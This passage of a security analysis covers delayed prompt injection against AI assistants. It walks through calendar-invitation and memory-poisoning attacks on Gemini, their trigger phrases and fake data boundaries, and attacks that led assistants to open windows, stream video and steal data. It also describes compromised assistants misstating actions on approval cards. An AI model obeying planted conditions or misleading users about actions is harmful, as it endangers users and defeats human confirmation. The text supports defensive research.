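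This would detect tampering with the stored notes, but it wouldn't have detected Rehberger's attack, because Gemini saved his false entries through the proper tool. The author field might not have helped either. The save followed a genuine reply from the user, so a simple record would name the user or the memory tool as the author, even though the facts came from the Einstein document. The application therefore needs to fill in the origin from its own log of what was in the context, since the model may already have treated the attacker's instructions as the user's.

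For the false age in the Gemini attack, a useful record would look something like this:

| What to record | Entry for the false age | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the note | The user is 102 years old | The user can check it |
| Time and conversation | The chat with the Einstein summary | Finding other notes saved in the same chat |
| Untrusted data in the context | The uploaded document | Setting $\ell = 1$, and removing every note linked to a malicious document |
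| User's last message | A one-word reply | Showing that the user never stated the fact |
| Approval of the exact text | None | Deciding whether to clear the label |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the entry | Detecting later changes |

The record of a note's origin also has to cover text that reaches the assistant indirectly. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how ChatGPT passed web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. Tenable's researchers bypassed this separation by planting text that made SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer. If the application recorded only SearchGPT as the source, the note's history would omit the web page.

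Labels of this kind would be inconvenient because they show where a note may have come from, not whether it is false. A user's real preference would be labelled if the assistant saved it while a harmless email was in the context. Someone who often works with other people's documents would soon have at least one labelled note, and if the application loads every note into each conversation, all their conversations would then start as untrusted. Loading only the relevant notes would help, as would clearing the label when the user approves the text.

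The application has to record where a note came from when it saves the note, because the source may not last. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* describes an optional feature that writes memory files based on what a user does in other apps and on websites. OpenAI says the app deletes the raw records of that activity after 48 hours.

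## Calendar invitations that operate home devices and phone apps, 2025

By 2025 Gemini had more tools of the kind Rehberger had warned about. It could operate lights and boilers through Google Home, and on Android phones it could open web pages and start other apps. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attacker could use all of these tools through the title of a calendar invitation.

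The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. They presented the work that August at two security conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON. They ran every test on their own accounts, using Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, which by then ran on Gemini.

### The orchestrator and its agents

Nassi and colleagues describe Gemini as a hierarchy in which a central model, the orchestrator, talks to the user. For each request, the orchestrator plans a series of tasks and assigns them to agents, each of which has the tools for one service. The Calendar agent can list, create and delete events, the Home agent controls household devices, and the Utilities agent opens web addresses and apps on an Android phone.

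Google had built two guardrails into this structure:

- Only the orchestrator may start an agent. Agents can't start one another.
- Each agent's context is private. The orchestrator receives the agent's output and nothing else.

Even if a planted instruction takes over the Calendar agent completely, that agent has no tool for the boiler, can't invoke the Home agent, and can't access anything the Gmail agent has read. This separation is a sensible way to limit the damage from one compromised agent.

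The weak point is the output. If the user asks what is on this week, the titles of the events are the answer, so the Calendar agent has to return them. An attacker who writes an instruction into a title has put it in the one piece of text that the agent can't leave out. The attack on the boiler went like this:

1. The attacker sent an invitation whose title contained a condition: if the user says thanks, or something similar, turn on the boiler.
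2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and the orchestrator started the Calendar agent.
3. The Calendar agent read the events in its private context and returned them, including the planted title.
4. The orchestrator answered the user. Nothing had happened to the boiler yet.
5. The user thanked Gemini. The orchestrator still had the title in its context, and it started the Home agent.
6. The Home agent turned on the boiler.

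Both guardrails worked as designed at every step, and no agent started another agent or saw another agent's context. The guardrails separate the agents from each other, but the orchestrator reads every agent's output and can start any agent, so it is the confused deputy here.

It is less obvious why the attacker had to wait for the "thanks". SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, confirms that Google's protections stopped an injection from instantly activating an unrelated agent. The two guardrails don't explain this by themselves, since the orchestrator has the planted title by step 4 and can then start the Home agent. The same-turn block that Rehberger inferred would explain it. Another possible explanation is that the orchestrator makes its plan before it reads the calendar, so a planted title can influence only the next plan. In that case the protection would be partly an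 accident of the design, and a later version of Gemini that revised its plans midway might lose it.

Each planted title contained text imitating the end of the calendar data, a claim that the user had given Gemini a new role, and an action with the user replies that should trigger it.

Most of the triggers were polite replies such as "thanks" or "great", which people say when they have what they wanted and are about to stop paying attention. Almost any English word would meet the condition for deleting calendar events.

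### What the attacks reached

A planted invitation title made Gemini delete a random calendar event, and the researchers also got it to add events. The Calendar agent both read the title and carried out the action, so the attack didn't need to move between agents. The title still told Gemini to wait for the user's next message.

**Home devices.** Gemini opened windows, turned on a boiler and switched lights. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where the lights went out and the shutters on four windows rolled up. The researchers believe this was the first time an attack on a generative AI system had physical consequences.

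When a phone opens a web address, the server receives the phone's IP address, which gives an approximate location. The server can also start a download. To steal data, Nassi and colleagues used two invitations. One made Gemini write the titles of the day's meetings into a web address in its answer, and the other made it open that address when the user said thanks. The server received six titles. In a similar attack that began with the subject line of an email, the server received the subject of another email. Google had stopped Bard from leaking data through images in the chat in 2023, but that fix did not cover these requests, which came from the phone's own browser.

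**Video calls.** Gemini opened Zoom and joined the attacker's meeting with the user's camera on. In a version Wired describes, the user only had to answer "no" when Gemini asked whether it could do anything else. This attack and the browser attacks work only on Android because they depend on Android's permission to start other apps.

Some attacks changed only what Gemini told the user, so they needed no tool beyond the one that read the calendar. In one, Gemini announced a false medical diagnosis and then verbally abused the user, and in another it recommended a Kickstarter project.

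Nassi and colleagues count 14 demonstrated scenarios, but their descriptions support only 11. They infer that phishing would work because an attacker could replace the Kickstarter link with a link to a fake login page. They also infer that a worm could collect addresses from stolen email and send itself to them. They rely on Rehberger's earlier demonstration for the scenario of disinformation in long-term memory. SafeBreach later reported that the delay had not worked for saving memories in this research, although it had worked for the other tools. Google may have tightened the memory tool after Rehberger's report.

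Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement on the study, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own product. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, raised a stronger objection when he told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the attacks also worked through an email subject or a document title.

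This reply covers only part of the list. The study documents email versions of the Zoom attack and the theft of email subjects, but its attacks on home devices all came through the calendar. The study argues that most people keep the default settings, but that doesn't help if, as Wen says, the researchers had changed them. Still, one of the stricter settings accepts invitations from known senders, and the study's list of likely attackers includes a spouse, a boss and a former friend.

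### Scoring the risk

To estimate the risk these threats pose, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact, then looked up the resulting risk level in a table.

Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). Nearly all the threats received the same six:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
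|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 |
| Expertise | A degree-level knowledge of computers | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A common request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

$$L = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

An average score of 2.4 or higher is rated "very likely". Only phishing falls below that, with an average of 2.17, or "likely". It scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in a password or card number.

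An attack's impact rating is the worst of its four grades for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Opening the windows, for example, is a minor operational problem because the user can close them. It is a severe safety problem because a burglar could climb in, and a critical privacy problem because someone could photograph the people inside. The impact is therefore critical, and combined with a likelihood of "very likely", the overall risk is critical.

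| Reached | Scenario | Demonstrated | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Abusive content | Yes | Moderate | High |
| Chat | Spam | Yes | Minor | Medium |
| Chat | Phishing | No | Critical | Very high |
| Memory | Disinformation | No, cites Rehberger | Negligible | Low |
| Calendar | Deleting or adding events | Yes | Minor | Medium |
| Home | Opening windows | Yes | Critical | Critical |
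| Home | Turning on the boiler | Yes | Moderate | High |
| Home | Switching lights | Yes | Moderate | High |
| Browser | Downloading a file | Yes | Minor | Medium |
| Browser | Locating the user | Yes | Moderate | High |
| Browser | Stealing meeting titles | Yes | Severe | Very high |
| Browser | Stealing emails | Yes, a subject line | Critical | Critical |
| Browser | Worm | No | Critical | Critical |
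| Video call | Streaming the user on Zoom | Yes | Critical | Critical |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats carry a high to critical risk, but in their list ten of 14 do, which is 71 percent. The abstract for their 2025 DEF CON talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, also gives 73 percent, but for 15 attacks. The figure is probably left over from an earlier count, since 11 of 15 would be 73 percent.

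The difference of two points is unimportant, but it is less clear what "likelihood" means here. None of the six factors is the chance that Gemini will obey the planted text. An attack that works every time and an attack that works one time in fifty would both score 2.5. The study gives no success rates, so its scores describe how easy the attack is to try. (A later study on which Nassi also worked, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, does give rates: 43 to 83 percent for delayed instructions across nine products including Google Assistant, against at most 3 percent for immediate ones.)

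Averaging the factors is also questionable, because an attacker has to meet all the requirements at once. An attack that depended on knowing how Google had implemented the assistant would score 0 for knowledge. If it were as easy as possible on every other factor, it would still average 2.5 and count as very likely, even though hardly anyone could carry it out.

The impact grades are judgements too, and the researchers wrote the scale with their own attacks in mind. Its examples of a moderate safety impact include switching on a boiler and switching off the lights in a flat, but a light coming on could reasonably count as minor. If all four moderate threats were graded minor, the share of threats at high or above would drop from 71 to 43 percent. The likelihood scores matter less, since lowering every score by one step, such as from "very likely" to "likely", would leave the same ten threats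 at high or above.

The percentage adds little to the evidence from the videos, but the attacks are still harmful. The study shows that it was possible to stream someone's camera to a stranger, which is serious on any scale.

### Which mitigations act on a later turn

Nassi and colleagues propose a long list of mitigations but don't sort them by whether they would stop a delayed tool call, which most of their attacks used. The last column below shows whether each mitigation would stop one.

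| Mitigation | How it works | Effect on a delayed call |
|---|---|---|
| Context isolation | Each agent shares only its output, and only with the orchestrator | None, because the condition travels in the output |
| Chaining prevention | Agents can't start each other, and a second tool call by the same agent needs the user's approval | None if the count restarts with each user message |
| Input and output checks | Fixed rules look for offensive words and for the @ sign that addresses an agent | Can catch the condition when it first arrives |
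| Control flow integrity | The user approves actions that involve outside data, or the assistant may not start agents or save memories after reading such data | Blocks the call if the record of outside data lasts into later turns |
| A/B testing | The software compares the session with a simulated one that lacks the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ | Can block the call if the simulation also removes the data from earlier turns |
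| Countdown | The assistant announces an action and shows a cancel button | Works in any turn if the user is watching |
| Notice and undo | The assistant reports what it did and offers to reverse it | Works in any turn, but only after the action |
| Fewer permissions | The user switches off agents they don't need | Works in any turn, but the feature is gone |

The study recommends isolating contexts and barring agents from starting each other, but it also describes both as existing guardrails, and the attacks got past them. The new measure under chaining prevention is to require approval for a second tool call when several are made "in one inference". If that means one turn, the measure has the same gap as Gemini's original block, because in the boiler attack the call to the Home agent is the first call after the user says thanks.

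A check for the @ sign could have caught the boiler invitation in the first turn, before any delayed tool call. But the study's invitations for starting Zoom and locating the user contain no @ sign. The check is so narrow that an attacker who learned of it could probably avoid it.

Control flow integrity looks like the most promising defense. The study suggests a policy that stops the assistant from starting other agents after a tool has brought in outside data, but it doesn't specify how long the restriction lasts. If the restriction ends when the user sends the next message, it does no more than the same-turn block, and an attacker can still get around it by waiting for the user's "thanks". A restriction that lasted as long as the calendar text was in the context would also block actions triggered by that reply.

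The countdown is a useful last resort for actions such as opening a window. Nassi and colleagues leave it out of their calculations because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Users can also undo some actions, such as turning on the boiler, but not the theft of an email.

### How much the mitigations reduce the risk

The study then recalculates likelihood for an assistant with the first five mitigations in the table. It assumes that an attacker would now need a cluster of graphics processors, which lowers the equipment score from 3 to 1, and doctoral-level expertise in AI, which lowers the expertise score from 2 to 1. The attacker would also need to know in detail how the guardrails work and spend several months preparing, so both of those scores fall to 0. The scores for window of opportunity and user interaction do not change.

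$$L = \frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

This falls in the "unlikely" band, which runs from 0.6 to 1.2. With the new likelihood, six of the threats become medium risks, four low and four very low.

One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six medium threats would be high again. If a laptop were enough after all, that would add two points.

Giving every kind of attack the same new score is also a problem, because the mitigations don't apply equally. For attacks in which an agent misuses its own tools, such as deleting events, the only mitigation the study counts is chaining prevention. In the demonstration, Gemini read the calendar in one turn and deleted the event after the user's next message. If the approval rule counts only calls within a single turn, it would not have applied, and the likelihood should have stayed at 2.5.

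The assumption about expertise is harder to accept than the arithmetic. Nassi and colleagues set out to refute the belief that attacking these assistants takes graphics processors, inside knowledge and machine-learning specialists, yet their calculation for a protected assistant assumes all three. Guardrails surely do make an attack harder. A cluster of processors might help someone search for wording that fools a classifier, but it is of little use against a fixed rule, such as one that stops counting when a new turn starts. To get past such a rule, an attacker has to find out what it checks, and anyone with an account can run experiments to do that.

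Later events support this doubt but don't settle it, because Google's fixes differed from the study's list. Google had deployed confirmations, link checks and injection classifiers before the study came out. On 17 August 2025, a week after the DEF CON talk, SafeBreach reported to Google a way around them that it had found by trial and error. *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (Gülen, 2026) describes another attack, in which researchers at Miggo Security used ordinary language in an event description to extract private calendar data.

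## Google's fixes and what a user's yes can authorise, 2025–2026

Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) two months before Nassi and colleagues presented their calendar attacks. It lists five protections around Gemini, in addition to training the model on examples of attacks. For a delayed injection, it matters whether each protection acts when the text arrives or when a tool is called.

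| Protection | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Models trained on known attacks look for malicious instructions in emails and files, then remove the affected text or block the whole answer | When text arrives |
| Reminders to the model | Extra instructions around the content tell Gemini to do the user's task and ignore any orders in the content | When text arrives and Gemini reads it |
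| Link and markdown sanitising | Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, and it removes suspicious links | Neither; it acts on Gemini's answer |
| User confirmation | Gemini asks before certain risky operations | When a tool is called |
| Notices to the user | A banner reports that Google blocked something and links to a help page | After another protection has acted |

The classifiers can catch a delayed injection, because the whole condition is already in the email or invitation when Gemini fetches it. If they miss it, the condition stays in the context. The reminders may stay there too, but Google doesn't say whether Gemini receives them again in later turns. Sanitising doesn't affect tool calls.

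The confirmation is therefore the only one of the five that acts at the moment of a delayed call. In Google's example, the user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini shows the details of three events and asks the user to confirm. The details are useful, but this user wanted the deletion. The example doesn't show what Gemini would display if a stranger's invitation had prompted the deletion.

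In a later post, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) groups confirmations and link sanitising with rules about which tools may follow one another. All of these are fixed rules under a central policy engine, so Google can change them faster than it can retrain a classifier. Gavish gives no success rates and doesn't say how far back in a conversation the tool rules apply. A rule that covers only the current turn would miss a delayed call.

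### SafeBreach's test of the new check

A researcher at SafeBreach then tried delayed calls again, mainly on Gemini's voice assistant. Gemini now refused every time a planted instruction told it to open a window once the user said "yes" or "thanks", although the same kind of instruction had opened windows in the calendar study. SafeBreach doesn't give the number of attempts.

Gemini did open the window if the user asked for it outright. It also did so if it had just asked whether to open the window and the user said yes. From this the researcher inferred that Google had added a check that compares the user's last message with Gemini's last output. If $r$ is that output, $m$ is the user's reply and $c$ is the tool call, the check is roughly

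$$\text{decision}(c) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } r \text{ and } m \text{ together read as a request for } c \\ \text{block} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This account of the new check, like Rehberger's account of the same-turn block, is inferred from outside Google. If it is right, the new check improves on the same-turn block, which ignored the content of the user's message. "Thanks" after a list of appointments doesn't read as a request to turn on a boiler, so the new check would block that call.

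However, consent that the user did not knowingly give could still satisfy the check. SafeBreach used such consent to again control home devices and stream a user's video on Zoom. It also saved a false name to Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task that read the user's recent messages, neither of which had worked in the calendar research.

SafeBreach says it reported its findings to Google in August 2025, and that Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to the content classifier had stopped both the injections and the delayed calls. SafeBreach, which published the research on 3 June 2026, is the only source for Google's confirmation and doesn't mention retesting the attacks itself.

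Google's decision to fix this in the classifier is a little odd, because the classifier acts when text arrives and the weakness was in a check at the tool call. A better classifier can keep a known attack away from the model, and Google retrains its classifiers as it learns of new attacks. But if an attacker finds wording that the classifier misses, the check at the tool call may be as easy to satisfy as before. Delayed instructions still succeeded on Google Assistant in trials that Szczepaniak and colleagues ran in August 2026.

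### What a sound confirmation needs

The check relies on the conversation, including the model's messages. Once the model has read an attacker's text, its questions and statements are poor evidence of what the user has agreed to.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a stricter test, under which an approval protects the user only if a compromised assistant can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that then runs. They take the second condition partly from European payment rules, which tie a customer's approval code to the amount and payee on the screen and invalidate the code if either changes.

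For a tool call $c$, including all its arguments, this works as follows:

1. Ordinary software, not the model, draws a card $R(c)$ from the call itself. Two different calls must never produce the same card.
2. The user approves the card through a control that the model can't operate.
3. The software stores a hash of the approved call, $h(c)$.
4. When the assistant asks to run a call $c'$, the software runs it only if $h(c') = h(c)$, and only once.

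In the boiler attack, the card would name the Home agent, the boiler and the action of turning it on. It should also show where the request came from: an invitation from a named sender entered the conversation in the previous turn, and the user's last message was "thanks". The user would have to press a button on the card to go ahead. Typing or saying "yes" would not work, because people say yes to an assistant for many reasons. Requiring a button press matters even more with voice, since Gemini's voice assistant opens the microphone by itself after asking a question.

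Simulation results strongly support having software generate the approval card. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 pairs of user tasks and injected actions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests attacks on simulated assistants. The compromised assistant misrepresented the action it was asking the user to approve. Attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time when the assistant wrote the card, but only 3 percent of the time when software generated it from the actual call. The policy allowed all the actions in that 3 percent without approval.

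The simulated approver in that test compared every card perfectly with the task, which no person does. Another simulated approver believed whatever the assistant wrote. The card still included the assistant's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and with this approver the success rate rose back to 54 percent. It fell to 5 percent when the researchers removed the box. The result matters because many developers would probably include such an explanation to be helpful, but it follows almost directly from how the researchers defined the approver.

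Fifteen current language models also served as approvers. They caught 30 percent of attacks when shown the assistant's description and 98 percent when shown the software's card. When shown the card, they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. None of these experiments involved people.

A trusted card on the same machine gave the same result as a card on a second device in 137 of 140 test conditions, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. The attacker never controlled the machine's display in these tests, so the result doesn't cover malware. But an attacker who sends a calendar invitation doesn't control the phone's display either, so a button in the app should be enough to stop them from answering the card.

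### How much people notice on a better card

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested different cards on 80 people. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the assistant copy the raw invoices into a file, and the assistant then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are fine, so the problem is visible only in the file's history. A delayed tool call is similar because its cause is in an earlier turn.

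Each person saw one of four kinds of card and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the card showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
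| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether stating the effect in a sentence helped. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95 percent interval ranged from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 20 for each card, and the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance.

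Even with the best card, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so the approval rate could well be higher in real use. Someone whose assistant asks for permission 200 times before anything goes wrong has much less reason to stay alert.

### Dialogs that omit or misstate the facts

Some products show users far less than any of these cards do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts that ask whether to allow an action without giving any context.

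A more awkward case is a prompt whose reasons rest on forged facts. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the attacker's text passes for information that the assistant normally trusts, such as the author of a comment, the label of a button or the record of a completed check. The text contains no instruction for the model to obey, and the assistant carries on with the user's task using false information.

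They demonstrated this on products that ask for permission. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, asked before clicking but didn't specify which element it would click or why. A user who wanted a summary of product reviews could therefore approve a click on the "buy" button. The coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI asked before running a command and displayed their reasoning, which was that a project's maintainer had recommended it. In fact, a stranger had forged the maintainer's name.

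Showing the exact command wouldn't necessarily help in the second case. Many users would approve an unfamiliar command because they thought the maintainer had written it. So the card also has to show the comment's true author, and the software has to take that name from the service's own records rather than from the model, which will give the forged name.

Choi and colleagues also tested defences on an assistant running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Without added defences, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, while forged data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. One defence used a second model to review the assistant's actions. It let through 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but its warning gave the correct reason in only one of those 14 cases.

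Only one defence stopped every attack. It strictly tracked the source of all data, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 86.5 to 36.5 percent. Giving data fields random labels that an attacker can't predict cut the attack's success rate to 28.7 percent and barely affected ordinary tasks. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but his team hadn't heard of any fix.

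### Approval fatigue

Even a perfect card doesn't protect users who don't read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on this. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in the company's coding assistant. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

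There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic published them to support a product that replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment, so a wrong answer couldn't damage anything of theirs. A shell command is also harder to understand than "turn on the boiler". But the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue, and a low starting point makes it worse.

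Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied a related problem, whether people notice that an attacker has compromised their assistant. In the study, 303 people used an assistant that the researchers had compromised for everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6 percent of users noticed something unusual when they saw a single notice at the start, compared with 20.0 percent when a reminder appeared beside each answer and 25.0 percent when a dialog interrupted them at suspicious output. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table gives 183, 60 and 60. With groups of 60, the difference between the reminder and the dialog could easily be chance.

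Fatigue also leads people to turn off confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some incidents involved both. A standing approval is especially useful to someone planting a delayed instruction, because no confirmation prompt appears when the trigger arrives. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes how an "always allow" rule from one session can authorise a tool call in a later one.

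These are reasons to ask rarely. Anthropic's users reject 3 percent of individual permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people evidently read the plans. An assistant could operate a lamp without asking in most conversations, and ask only when untrusted data is in the context and the user hasn't clearly requested the action. To do that, the software has to keep a record of what is in the context, and that record would also supply the card's line about where a request came from.

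### Countdowns and undo

A countdown with a cancel button, which Nassi and colleagues suggested, interrupts people less than a confirmation does, but it treats silence as consent.

Let $p$ be the chance that the user is looking at the screen, and $q$ the chance that someone who is looking recognises the action as unwanted. Suppose that someone who isn't looking presses nothing. Then an unwanted action goes ahead with probability

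$$P_{\text{confirm}} = p(1-q), \qquad P_{\text{countdown}} = 1 - pq$$

A countdown lets through a larger share of unwanted actions than a confirmation does, and the difference is $1-p$, the chance that the user is not looking. If half of users are looking and half of those recognise the problem, a confirmation lets through 25 percent of unwanted actions and a countdown 75 percent. With a trigger such as "thanks", $p$ is likely to be low.

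Undo can't reverse data theft, and repairing other harm can take more than reversing a step. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people compared videos of agents trying to limit the damage after, for example, sending a spam email, and judged which agent had done the right thing.

Undo is more useful for deciding which actions need the user's attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, and that irreversible actions should get stronger warnings or an extra confirmation. An assistant could then switch on a lamp and offer to undo it, but show the full confirmation card before opening a window or sending a file.

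## Tracking untrusted data across the whole conversation, 2025–2026

The simplest way to fix the same-turn block is to stop resetting its record of untrusted data whenever the user sends a message. Rehberger essentially gives developers this advice on Embrace the Red.

### A label that doesn't reset

As before, $u(t)$ is 1 if the assistant has fetched untrusted data in turn $t$. The untrusted label for the whole conversation is

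$$U(t) = \max\big(U(t-1),\, u(t)\big), \qquad U(0) = 0$$

It changes to 1 with the first stranger's email and stays there until the conversation ends. The guardrail blocks sensitive tools, or asks the user to confirm them, whenever $U(t) = 1$. (A conversation that loads a labelled memory should start with $U(0) = 1$.)

Suppose a stranger's email tells the assistant to open the user's tax return when the user says thanks. The table shows each label's value when the model requests a tool.

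| Step | $u$ | Same-turn block | $U$ | Label that doesn't reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: the user wants a mail summary, and the model requests the mail | 0 | Allow | 0 | Allow |
| Turn 2: the user says thanks, and the model requests the tax return | 0 | Allow | 1 | Block or confirm |
| Turn 3: the user wants the lamp on, and the model requests the lamp | 0 | Allow | 1 | Block or confirm |

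The new rule stops the attack in turn 2 but also interrupts the genuine request in turn 3, because both involve calls to sensitive tools while $U$ is 1. If the user then asks whether any new mail has arrived, the guardrail interrupts that too, since reading mail is also a sensitive call.

$U$ stays at 1 even if the application clears the email from the context, because the assistant's summary may repeat the planted condition.

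### What the label costs

Most long conversations will end up with the label. If each turn independently has probability $p$ of bringing in outside text, the conversation will be labelled after $n$ turns with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.2$, that is 89 percent after ten turns. A conversation that opens with a request for a mail summary will be labelled from the first answer.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft measured how such tracking affects the share of tasks an assistant completes in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They used AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. One test assistant kept a single label for its entire history and refused consequential actions once the label was untrusted. With no attacker present, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in banking and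 from 93.3 to 20.0 percent in Slack. Completion of travel tasks didn't fall, because the policy allowed many of the travel tools as long as private data went only to people entitled to read it.

Many of the banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule against acting on untrusted text will make the assistant fail these tasks, however well a developer implements it.

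These figures don't include the downside of keeping the label for later turns. Each AgentDojo task in this test begins with one user message and ends with one reply, so $u$ and $U$ are always equal, and a same-turn block with the same list of tools would have failed the same tasks. The benchmark has no tasks like the request for the lamp in turn 3, where keeping the label causes an additional problem.

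### Starting again with a clean context

An application can reset the label to 0 by discarding the context. "Turn on the lamp" makes sense by itself, so the application could send the model that one sentence in a new conversation and let it operate the lamp without asking. The new context must contain nothing from the old one, because a summary of the earlier chat or a note in long-term memory could carry over the planted condition.

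Reducing the conversation history might harm answers less than one would expect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that, in real conversations, models often answer about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. Many follow-up messages contain enough instruction for the model to answer without the earlier conversation. In math problems spread over several turns, removing the model's earlier replies recovered some lost performance. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human annotations at least 90 percent of the time.

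That study measured the quality of answers, not security or tool calls. An application defending against injections would have to drop the fetched emails as well as the replies. It would also need the previous reply to understand a user who types "yes" or asks for "the second one". Attackers like to use such short answers as triggers, so the application can't simply restore the history for them.

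### Plans made before the assistant reads anything

Another approach is to choose the tool calls before any untrusted text arrives. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. One of the six is plan-then-execute. Their example is a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe:

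1. The model reads the request and writes a plan with two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe.
2. The software fixes the plan and runs the first call.
3. The calendar text goes into the body of the email, and the software runs the second call.

An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a third call. In this plan it can't change the recipient either, because the model wrote the address before seeing the calendar.

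The actions still available to an assistant may be enough for an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file-organising assistant that has committed to only searching for and moving files. A planted instruction could still make it search for private files and move them to a public network drive.

They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness under the design, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the choice of tool calls depended on the data. It did in 5 percent of office tasks, 10 percent of travel tasks and more than 40 percent of banking and Slack tasks, which supports the expectation for office work but not for everything else.

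*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) attributes the protection to timing, because the agent writes its entire plan before it takes in any outside data. This is true of the first turn in a chat, but when the user replies with thanks, the model has to write a new plan. If it receives the usual transcript, it will read its own summary of the stranger's email before planning. The condition planted by a delayed injection can then put a tool call into the new plan, and the software will run it like any other.

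Without a label, plan-then-execute has the same weakness as the same-turn block. It protects each turn only from text that arrives during that turn. The boiler attack on Gemini may have exploited this weakness.

Szczepaniak and colleagues make a similar objection to several preventive designs, including some that train models to separate instructions from data. These designs assume that an injection overrides the user's request or calls a tool outside the plan, but a delayed injection doesn't have to do either.

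### A separate model for untrusted text

If the model that calls tools never reads a stranger's email, it can't act on a condition in that email, in the current turn or a later one. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with this separation, now usually called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text, and ordinary software passes data between the two.

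If the quarantined model finds an address in an email, the software stores the address in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can request a message with that variable as the recipient, and the software fills in the address when it makes the tool call.

The quarantined model can also return a value from a short list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest finding invoices among a user's files by running a separate model on each file and allowing it to answer only yes or no. An attacker can write a file that the model wrongly counts as an invoice, but could get the same result by sending an invoice.

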